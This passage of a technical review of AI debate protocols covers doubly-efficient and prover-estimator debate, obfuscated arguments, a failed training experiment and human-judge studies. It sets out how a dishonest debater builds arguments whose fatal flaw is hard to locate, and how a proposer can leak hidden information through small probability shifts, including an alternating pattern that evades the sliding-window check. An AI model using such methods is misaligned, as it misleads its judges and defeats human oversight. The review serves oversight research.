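With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance that a single debate catches a false claim is only 1/64. However, an honest proposer who can answer every smaller claim and find a stable enough argument never loses, so one loss in repeated debates is enough to reject the claim. About 190 repetitions catch a false claim 95% of the time. By comparison, if each claim splits into 99 smaller ones over three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 claims. But with ρ = 50, the critic would need about 374,000 repetitions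 to reach the same 95%.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better on the same argument. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the judge and critic together consult human judgement *m* times. Then some other set of human judgements would reverse the answer, but change the chance that the judge and critic accept the claim by at most *m*/ρ^*h*. To be right 95% of the time with either set of judgements, they need at least 0.9ρ^*h* consultations, or 58 in the example with ρ = 4. The protocol is "instance-optimal" because this limit applies to each question, not just the hardest ones.

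This limit is consistent with the first protocol, in which the judge checks a single step, because the limit also counts the critic's consultations. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic would have to check all 970,299 claims itself to find the one to show the judge.

The judge's reason for relying on the unchecked claims is also different here. The critic used a known random rule, rather than its view of which claims looked sound, to pick the one to check, so the judge learns about the others as an auditor learns about a set of accounts from a sample.

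If the judge can rely so heavily on random checks, it may not need a critic. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They instead have a single proposer prove its result to the judge. An earlier theorem shows that this fails for some computations that rely on a black box. For example, if the result depends on every human judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

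Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements, ε, are wrong. The proposer also has to prove that its result follows from the judgements it reported. With ε = 1%, a false result then requires more than 1% of those judgements to be wrong, and a random sample of 300 would include at least one wrong judgement about 95% of the time. The assumption seems reasonable for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. If one mistake can reverse the conclusion, a random check will probably miss it, so the judge still needs a critic who can find it.

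### What accurate claims can still reveal

All these theorems are about whether the verdict is right. In the bridge example from Holland and colleagues, the judge correctly finds the bridge unsafe, but the debater chooses its evidence to suggest something else as well. They call this task-admissible latent optimisation, which means that the debater chooses, from the strategies that win often enough, the one that best serves another aim.

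They study one such aim, revealing information about a hidden hypothesis, *Q*, that the judge hasn't asked about. They measure this by the mutual information between *Q* and everything the judge sees, given the question. This is how much seeing the debate reduces uncertainty about *Q*, in bits. It is zero if the debate reveals nothing about *Q*, and one bit if *Q* had two equally likely possibilities and the debate settles which is true. The measure doesn't depend on whether the judge notices the information or interprets it correctly.

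Even an honest search can reveal information. Suppose a program searches a list for any marked entry, and *Q* is the half of the list that contains three-quarters of the marked entries. The program tries entries at random and returns the first marked one it finds. Its answer is always correct, but anyone who sees it can guess *Q* with 75% accuracy, a gain of about 0.19 bits if both halves were equally likely to be *Q* beforehand. A program with access to *Q* can reveal more by trying one half more often, and its answer will still be correct.

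In the protocol for varying judgements, the proposer can add a small amount, Δ, to every probability it reports if *Q* is true, and subtract Δ if *Q* is false. When Δ is below 1/(16*D*), an honest critic almost never has grounds to stop the debate. If the proposer would have won with probability 2/3 without the shift, it wins with probability between about 0.65 and 0.68 with it.

Each step reveals very little, but the total grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about *Q*. If the proposer halves the shift, it needs about four times as many steps to reveal as much. With *K* = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2400. If every true probability is 50% and the shift is just under this limit, an observer who knows the true probabilities can guess *Q* correctly about 53% of the time after 10,000 steps and 80% after a million. This channel matters only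 for very long debates, at least with these constants.

Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge a persistent bias through a sliding-window check of the last *W* steps. The judge samples human judgement on each step and adds up the signed differences between the samples and the reported probabilities. The critic wins if the absolute value of the total is at least √*W*/(4*D*).

Honest errors partly cancel, so their total grows only as √*W*, whereas a constant shift of Δ adds up to *W*Δ. The check therefore catches shifts of 1/(*D*√*W*) or more. An honest proposer with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, while a proposer that shifts its reports by this much wins with probability at most 1/150.

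With *K* = 1, detecting a shift of 1/2400 takes a window of 256 steps and, by the protocol's formula, about 11 billion human judgements. The debaters' work at each step stays the same.

The check also catches only one pattern. A proposer could add Δ on odd steps and subtract it on even ones if *Q* is true, and do the reverse if *Q* is false. The differences would cancel within the window, but an observer who knew the pattern would learn just as much. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied. For the bridge, the judge would need a rule about which accurate evidence a debater must include, and a test of reported probabilities doesn't provide one.

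## When nobody can find the flaw: obfuscated arguments and the burden of proof

Doubly-efficient debate needs a critic that can work through the whole argument and find the first wrong step. When an argument is too long for that, the critic may know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. A protocol that accepts whatever the critic fails to refute will then accept the false conclusion.

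In Barnes and Christiano's debates about physics puzzles, the dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the right answer. They had changed the rules to deal with ambiguity, looping and other tricks, but found no rule that dealt with this one. Researchers had worried for years that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that dishonest debaters could often create such situations deliberately, in ordinary language, while seeming to argue honestly.

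### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for the dishonest debater:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the claim is substantial enough to support your answer if people assume it is true.
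4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.

The debater then defends each of these new claims in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has many false claims that it can take for granted, which makes a false answer easy to support. It never has to know which claims are false, and it probably does better not knowing, because if it knew, a critic that is a copy of the same model would know too.

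A version in formal logic lets us count the errors. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement, *F*. It picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. The second claim means "if *A*, then *F*", which in logic is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false.

To defend *A*, the debater picks another statement with a 50% chance, *B*, and makes two claims:

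- (1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
- (1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

To defend *A* ⇒ *F*, it picks a third such statement, *C*, and makes two more:

- (2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

The four claims together imply *F*, so they can't all be true. Exactly one of them is false, and *A*, *B* and *C* determine which:

| *A* | *B* | *C* | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
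| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

For example, if *A* is false and *B* is true, then *B* ⇒ *A* has a true left side and a false right side, so claim 1.1 is false. Claim 1.2 is true because its left side is false. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 are true because *A* ⇒ *F* is true whenever *A* is false.

If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. A critic who can't work out whether *A*, *B* and *C* are true can only guess which claim is false.

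The debater can keep splitting every claim like this, and exactly one claim at the lowest level will still be false. After *h* levels of splitting there are 2^*h* claims, so a critic who picks one at random finds the false one with probability 1/2^*h*. The table also shows how many separate debates a critic who guesses afresh each time needs for a 95% chance of finding it.

| Levels of splitting (*h*) | Claims at the bottom | Chance of finding the flaw in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
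|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 11 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 3,067 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 in a million | about 3.1 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1 in a billion | about 3.2 billion |

With ten levels, the false argument survives 1,023 out of 1,024 challenges. By the formula for unchallenged claims, the judge learns almost nothing from its survival. In training, the proposer would get the reward for a false answer nearly every time.

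### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any factors besides 1 and itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that it does. To show that the test is reliable, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never gets this wrong.

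The example is simplest if the debaters consider only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, where it has exactly one prime factor. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* in this range so that the factor seems equally likely to lie on either side, then claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it.

The honest debater knows from the primality test that one of the two claims is false, but not which one. A debater who could reliably pick the false half could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater's best reply is "I don't know which claim is wrong, but one of them must be." The dishonest debater can make the same reply to the proof about the primality test.

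If the debaters keep expanding both arguments, each ends with one side saying that a small claim is correct and the other saying that it is very probably, but not certainly, correct. Such claims are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, so the judge can tell the arguments apart only by checking many of them.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would be a problem in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there isn't one, whereas nobody would expect to find the mistake in the factoring argument. A reader also asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest proof.

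In other cases the difference may be less obvious. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, even though they could check every step.

### Why an honest argument can look the same

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They published three such arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every claim, because at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

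This judgement comes from the team that built the arguments. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically. She also thought AI models might be better than people at building such arguments.

A judge may not be able to recognise obfuscated arguments by their form. They are long, and they fail if any one of many claims is false, but honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long, and a mistake in any of many claims could undermine them too.

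A mismatch between a debater's argument and its real reason for its belief doesn't work well as a sign of dishonesty either, because an honest debater may also have to give an argument that differs from its own reasoning. A physicist can often see the answer to a puzzle using concepts and shortcuts learned from hundreds of similar problems. A judge without that experience needs either a justification of each shortcut or a longer argument without them. The physicist may be much less able to spot a mistake in the longer argument than in their own reasoning.

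One reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step but expected the reasons for calling an argument obfuscated to be hard to defend. An expert might only be able to say that one way of approaching the problem feels messy and another feels clean. She thought debate probably works badly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning.

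An honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This works only if that claim is true, the debater knows it is true, and the debater can show the judge that it is. A debater relying on intuition from seeing many examples may know the claim is true but be unable to show it to the judge.

### Arguments small or robust enough to search

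Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when the critic could find its flaws by searching at random. A random search can find them if the argument is small or robust. An argument is robust if its conclusion can be false only when many of its claims are false.

Suppose 1,000 claims support a conclusion. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 200 of the claims are false, checking 14 claims at random will find a false one about 96% of the time when the conclusion is false. If one false claim is enough to make the conclusion false, a judge would need to check 950 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it.

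Checking 950 of 1,000 claims also makes debate rather pointless. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computing power for that, the debaters could write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judges could check all of them for mistakes.

Debate might still let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computing power used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

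### Making the proposer find the error

Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments by moving the burden of proof from the critic to the proposer. Its name comes from calling the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. The 2026 version works as follows:

1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes. The proposer gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the critic gives its answer a higher probability.
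2. The proposer says whether the critic's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the larger claim. If it differs from the critic's earlier estimate in the direction the proposer named, the proposer gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the proposer loses.
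5. The proposer chooses one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim.
6. When the claims are small enough, the judge decides whether the last one is true. The proposer gains or loses depending on how far the critic's estimate was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

Whatever the proposer gains, the critic loses. The amount at stake increases with every round.

Suppose the critic gives a true claim a 20% chance. The proposer says this is too low and splits the claim. If the critic's new probabilities imply a 70% chance, the proposer gains 0.5 times the stake for that round. If they still imply 20%, the proposer gains nothing yet, but at least one of the new estimates must be wrong, and the proposer can pursue it.

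The four-claim argument from formal logic illustrates an obfuscated argument. The critic knows that *F* is false but can't tell which claim is wrong. It gives *F* a 0% chance of being true, says that exactly one of the four claims is false, and gives each claim a 75% chance. These estimates are consistent and describe exactly what the critic knows.

The proposer now has to name an estimate that is wrong. If it says one of the 75% estimates is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. If it says the estimate is too high, its average is also zero. It gets no opening reward either, because the critic gave its answer no chance of being right.

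If the critic had to name the false claim, the proposer would win three out of four debates with the same argument. Not knowing which claim is false helps the proposer under the old default verdict but hurts it under the new one.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but its author may know no more than the reviewer about where they are. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can estimate that each part has some chance of containing a bug, and the author has to show that these estimates are too pessimistic.

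### Stability and the honest proposer

An honest proposer also needs protection, because a dishonest critic could spread a large error over many claims so that each is only slightly off. The protocol protects the proposer only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each of the critic's estimates for the smaller claims lead to an error of at most ρε in the probability implied for the larger claim. Here ρ is fractional block sensitivity, the same measure of delicacy that Li and colleagues use.

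Completeness here means that an honest proposer can guarantee itself a certain reward, whatever the critic does. This requires that the proposer can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the argument is stable at every level.

Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels. The opening reward is worth up to 1/256, and the stakes in the following rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If the critic says at the start that a true claim is certainly false, it deprives the proposer of that reward. To stay consistent, it must then misjudge at least one claim by 25 percentage points at the first level, 6.25 points at the second and about 1.6 points at the third.

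The proposer always pursues the worst estimate. If the critic keeps lying to the end, the judge's answer gives the proposer at least 1/64. If the critic switches to the truth earlier, its error is larger but the stake is smaller, and the proposer still gains at least 1/64. Either way, the critic loses at least four times what it saved by lying.

### Why the proposer moves first

Soundness here means that a proposer who often gives wrong answers can't earn as much as an honest one. For every strategy the proposer might use, there is a critic, built from a limited number of copies of the proposer, that keeps the proposer's average reward to at most:

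P(the proposer's answer is correct)/ρ^(*h*+1) + η

Here *h* is the number of levels, and η is a small amount that the critic can reduce by using more computing power. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, a proposer that is always right can earn 1/256 per debate, while one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 80% of that, plus η. Developers can also use the proposer's average reward to test whether training worked, because it can be close to 1/256 only if the proposer is nearly always right.

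The critic needs only probabilities that this particular proposer can't tell from the correct answers, and doesn't have to know whether each claim is true. The proof starts with a critic that considers every combination of answers equally likely. If the proposer can tell the critic's probabilities from the correct answers, on average over many questions, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove that advantage and repeats the check. After a limited number of adjustments, the proposer has no advantage left.

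The proposer has to move first because the right critic depends on the proposer's strategy. The guarantee therefore applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a strategy knowing that a follower will respond with its best reply. Developers would update the critic several times for every update to the proposer, so that the proposer always trains against a critic that has adapted to it.

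However, nobody can run the procedure in the proof, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows that a good enough critic exists and isn't too large, but not that ordinary training will find it.

The critic may not be small in practice either. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for the 99 papers in the earlier example, so the proposer couldn't present all 99 in one split.

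The equilibrium theorem also requires nearly every question to have stable arguments that the proposer can answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it guarantees that the proposer is right more than 95% of the time only if such arguments exist for all but about one in 25,600 questions.

### What changed in the 2026 revision

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving explained stability with an example in which a critic that gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true should give the main claim, say, a 95% chance. Barnes replied that this was a strong condition since, as she understood it, the error in the larger claim had to be smaller than the largest error among the smaller claims.

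Even a fairly robust argument can fail that test if errors occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the critic gives each of the 66 a 90% chance of being sound. The critic can still give the claim only a 61% chance of being true by assuming that the papers tend to fail 17 at a time, which is just enough to reverse the majority.

The July 2026 revision corrects this by letting the error grow by a factor of ρ at each level and raising the stakes by the same factor each round. The argument from 66 papers then counts as stable, with a ρ of about 3.9. But this also shrinks an honest proposer's guaranteed reward by a factor of ρ with each level, so training needs more debates to distinguish honesty from dishonesty.

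The 2025 summary describes the scoring without an opening reward. Under that scoring, an honest proposer facing an accurate critic would say that every estimate was right and score zero, about the same as a liar. The revised protocol includes an opening reward, which gives the honest proposer a higher score than the liar.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Without stability, the protocol is still safe in the sense that it doesn't reward false arguments, but it may not reward true ones either. Suppose a true conclusion depends on all of 1,000 claims, and the protocol has one level and ρ set to 4. A dishonest critic says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one of the claims is wrong, and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. Because these estimates are consistent, the proposer has to attack one of the 99.9% figures. The proposer is right that the figure is too low,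 but gains only 0.001. With a stable argument, the proposer would have gained at least 0.0625.

Setting ρ to 1,000 would protect this argument, but then the protocol would need about as many debates as there are claims. For an argument that needs all its claims, ρ^*h* equals the number of claims at the bottom, so debate saves no work over checking every claim.

A long mathematical proof is an argument of this kind. One suggested solution is for debaters to write mathematical claims as proofs that software can check, and to use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. A safety case built on this protocol can allow for some unanswered questions, but the system won't be very useful if there are many of them.

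Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Their construction takes majority votes over redundant evidence, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Three studies that use the same flawed dataset are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and a judge may not be able to tell that they share a dataset.

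Irving added in the discussion that the proposer must also be able to answer the smaller claims. Mathematical methods can rewrite any problem so that there is plenty of independent evidence, which would make every argument stable, but they produce claims that the proposer can't answer.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. The protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol can avoid accepting false arguments simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

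She saw two reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. The second was that a protocol might be able to detect when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. The two RSA-2048 arguments differ in this respect, because mathematicians' concepts let them quickly see whether a lemma is right but don't help them guess which range contains a factor.

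The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues has the same drawback. It accepts exactly the same class of stable arguments and rejects delicate ones regardless of whether they are true. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements at each step but would fail if one of them changed. That is reasonable as a default, but it means that correct arguments of that form are still rejected.

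The protocol does give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Following the honest strategy is best for each debater whatever the other does, so the critic doesn't have to adapt to a particular proposer. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, rather than only on average. Li and colleagues expect these differences to make training more stable.

### When the proposer knows more than the critic

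Prover-estimator debate stops a proposer who can't find the flaw in its own argument. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the critic can also see the proposer's reasoning or context, the proposer shouldn't be able to hide anything from it. This no longer holds if the proposer is a different or stronger model.

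In the four-claim argument, for example, a proposer that knew claim 2.1 was false could say that the critic's 75% estimate for it was too high, and gain 0.75 every time. In the full protocol, a critic of similar ability would have lowered its estimate for claim 2.1 in advance.

Another reader asked about systematic errors by the judge, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. The critic could predict the judge's mistaken probabilities and give those instead of the true ones. But the judge's mistakes may be inconsistent with each other, in which case the proposer could choose a split where the critic has to contradict either the judge or its own earlier estimate. The proposer would gain in both cases. Irving agreed that systematic errors are a serious problem, though he thought protocols might be able to resist some kinds.

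### A first attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two stronger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They decided whether the final claims were true by majority vote over several checks.

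In the main experiment, the proposer and the critic both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three full debates per question. The researchers updated the critic every iteration using the Brier score, the squared difference between the critic's probability and the right answer (1 for true, 0 for false). They updated the proposer every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding the critic's errors and for reaching correct answers.

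Neither model clearly learned. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score was slightly less erratic than without training but didn't steadily improve. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero. The largest needed 200 GB of memory and four days for 120 iterations.

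Two of the problems appeared in a debate between the trained three-billion-parameter models. The proposer's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory, but they call the failure structural and not merely a result of small models. They think the rewards that make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium don't give models a way to learn it. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a suitable critic exists.

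Their experiment is weak evidence for a structural cause, though. The theory assumes that the proposer can produce a sensible argument and answer each part of it, and these models could do neither reliably. The proposer was updated only once every five iterations, or 20 times in 100 iterations, so it isn't surprising that its behaviour hardly changed. Even the three larger parts of the set-up (the passages, the splits and the final checks) were noisy enough to hide a small improvement.

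The protocol also makes the critic lose whatever the proposer gains from inconsistent estimates, whereas Guan and Hou trained the critic directly on the stronger models' verdicts about each smaller claim. That should have made the critic's task easier than in the situations debate is meant for, where nobody can supply those verdicts. It still failed, which suggests that giving good probabilities for freely worded claims is a difficult skill in itself, at least for models of this size.

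The experiment didn't test obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou recommend first getting reliable verdicts on the final claims, then training the critic alone until its probabilities are accurate, then training both models together, and adding hidden flaws last.

A separate question is how often people and models can find stable arguments for things they know. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, the researcher Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like here.

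## Whether debate improves human judgement

The theorems assume that the judge decides the last claim correctly. Experiments with people have mostly tested the simpler question of whether reading a debate helps someone choose the right answer. Researchers usually give non-experts a question that experts can answer, then measure how close a debate brings them to expert accuracy. Julian Michael, who ran some of the experiments, explains this design, called sandwiching, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

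### Early experiments where debate didn't help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took science fiction stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, the question set that Guan and Hou later used. Fourteen writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for a right or a wrong answer, supporting each argument with one to three quotations.

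The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and the two arguments before choosing an answer. In one comparison condition they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments, and in another they saw only the story. They were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments, and least accurate with only the story. The quotations helped, but the arguments had no clear effect. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

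The writers hadn't replied to each other, and Parrish and colleagues thought this might be why the arguments didn't help. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten professional writers wrote counter-arguments to existing arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, answered each question once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each answer and could read the story. In the comparison condition, they saw the quotations without any arguments.

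Judges could also decline to answer. The payment scheme at first made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. The table shows correct answers as a share of all responses, including declined ones, so declining lowers the figures.

| Condition | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Quotations and arguments, 60% threshold | 72.8% | 72.2% |
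| Quotations only, 75% threshold | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, 75% threshold | 60.6% | 64.7% |

With the 75% threshold, correct answers rose by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments, but they also rose by 3.4 points in the condition without arguments. With the 60% threshold, they fell by 0.6 points after the counter-arguments and stayed the same without them. Adding counter-arguments therefore changed accuracy by less than one point at either threshold. An experiment with 16 judges could miss a modest effect, but these results show no sign of a large one.

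One likely reason is that the judges could check the arguments themselves. They had the story in front of them and five minutes to read, so they had less need for an opponent to point out omissions.

### What changed when judges couldn't read the story

Michael and colleagues gave judges only the debaters' arguments and quotations, not the story itself. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, acted as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

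Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. The researchers estimated that someone with full access to the story would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

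In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. After several weeks of practice, 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

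The judge could not see the text, and in 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55%. Even a weak argument could therefore help if it came with a real quotation. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

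Hiding the text also puts consultancy at a disadvantage. A consultant defending the wrong answer has no reason to quote the passage that disproves it, but in a debate the opponent can quote that passage. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges failed to get key evidence out of the consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. Debate's 10-point advantage might therefore come from judges seeing both sides' evidence and not from the debaters' replies to each other. Double consultancy would separate these explanations, but neither experiment included it.

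Consultants, who had no opponent, quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a debater's claim becomes more believable when the opponent can't refute it, so the debater needs less evidence. Debaters may instead have quoted less because they needed the space to answer each other.

Their analysis of wrong verdicts shows how an unanswered claim can mislead. In 25% of the debates judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. In 21%, the honest debater failed to respond to their opponent, and in 46% the honest debater didn't use important evidence when it was needed. Some debates had more than one of these problems. Most of these debaters were experienced, had read the story and wanted to win, but their silence was still far from proof that a claim was true.

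### Contested claims about COVID-19

Science fiction stories have the advantage that judges don't already have views about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people do have views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 claims as true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses.

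Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask them questions. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a verdict chosen at random. Participants completed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
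| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage in final accuracy was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The test of whether debate's advantage depended on judges' beliefs was also inconclusive.

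Debate beats consultancy more easily when half the consultants have to argue for the wrong answer, and figures from Rahman and colleagues allow an estimate of the effect. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Consultancy scored 60% overall because about half the consultants were on the wrong side.

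If the consultant were right 90% of the time and judges responded in the same way, their accuracy would be:

0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 79%

That is better than the 70% judges achieved with debate. The two methods would be about equal with a consultant that was right 70% of the time. So these experiments show that debate is better when the AI is often wrong or trying to mislead, but not that it is better than asking one fairly reliable AI. The unreliable case matters most for supervision. In training, a judge who rejects only 37% of false answers would reward most of them.

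### What Carro and colleagues found

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

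Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The debater with the false statement also had to maintain a false general position, for example that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent could reply that Concorde had carried passengers. The software did not verify either debater's claims, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

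Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the change in the debate group was statistically significant. Both conditions raised average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, consultancy from 57 to 73 and debate from 58 to 68.

**Debate mainly protected right answers.** The number of people who changed their minds shows where the difference came from:

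| Condition | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected no larger a share of wrong answers than consultancy did. Its advantage was that far fewer people gave up a right answer.

Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. Among judges who began less than 40% confident, 12% of those with a right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41% after consultancy. Judges who began more confident also abandoned fewer right answers after debate than after consultancy. The number of wrong answers that judges corrected did not differ significantly between the two methods at any level of confidence. This is what one would expect if an opponent helps mainly by stopping false arguments from succeeding, although reading a separate case for the other answer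 might do the same.

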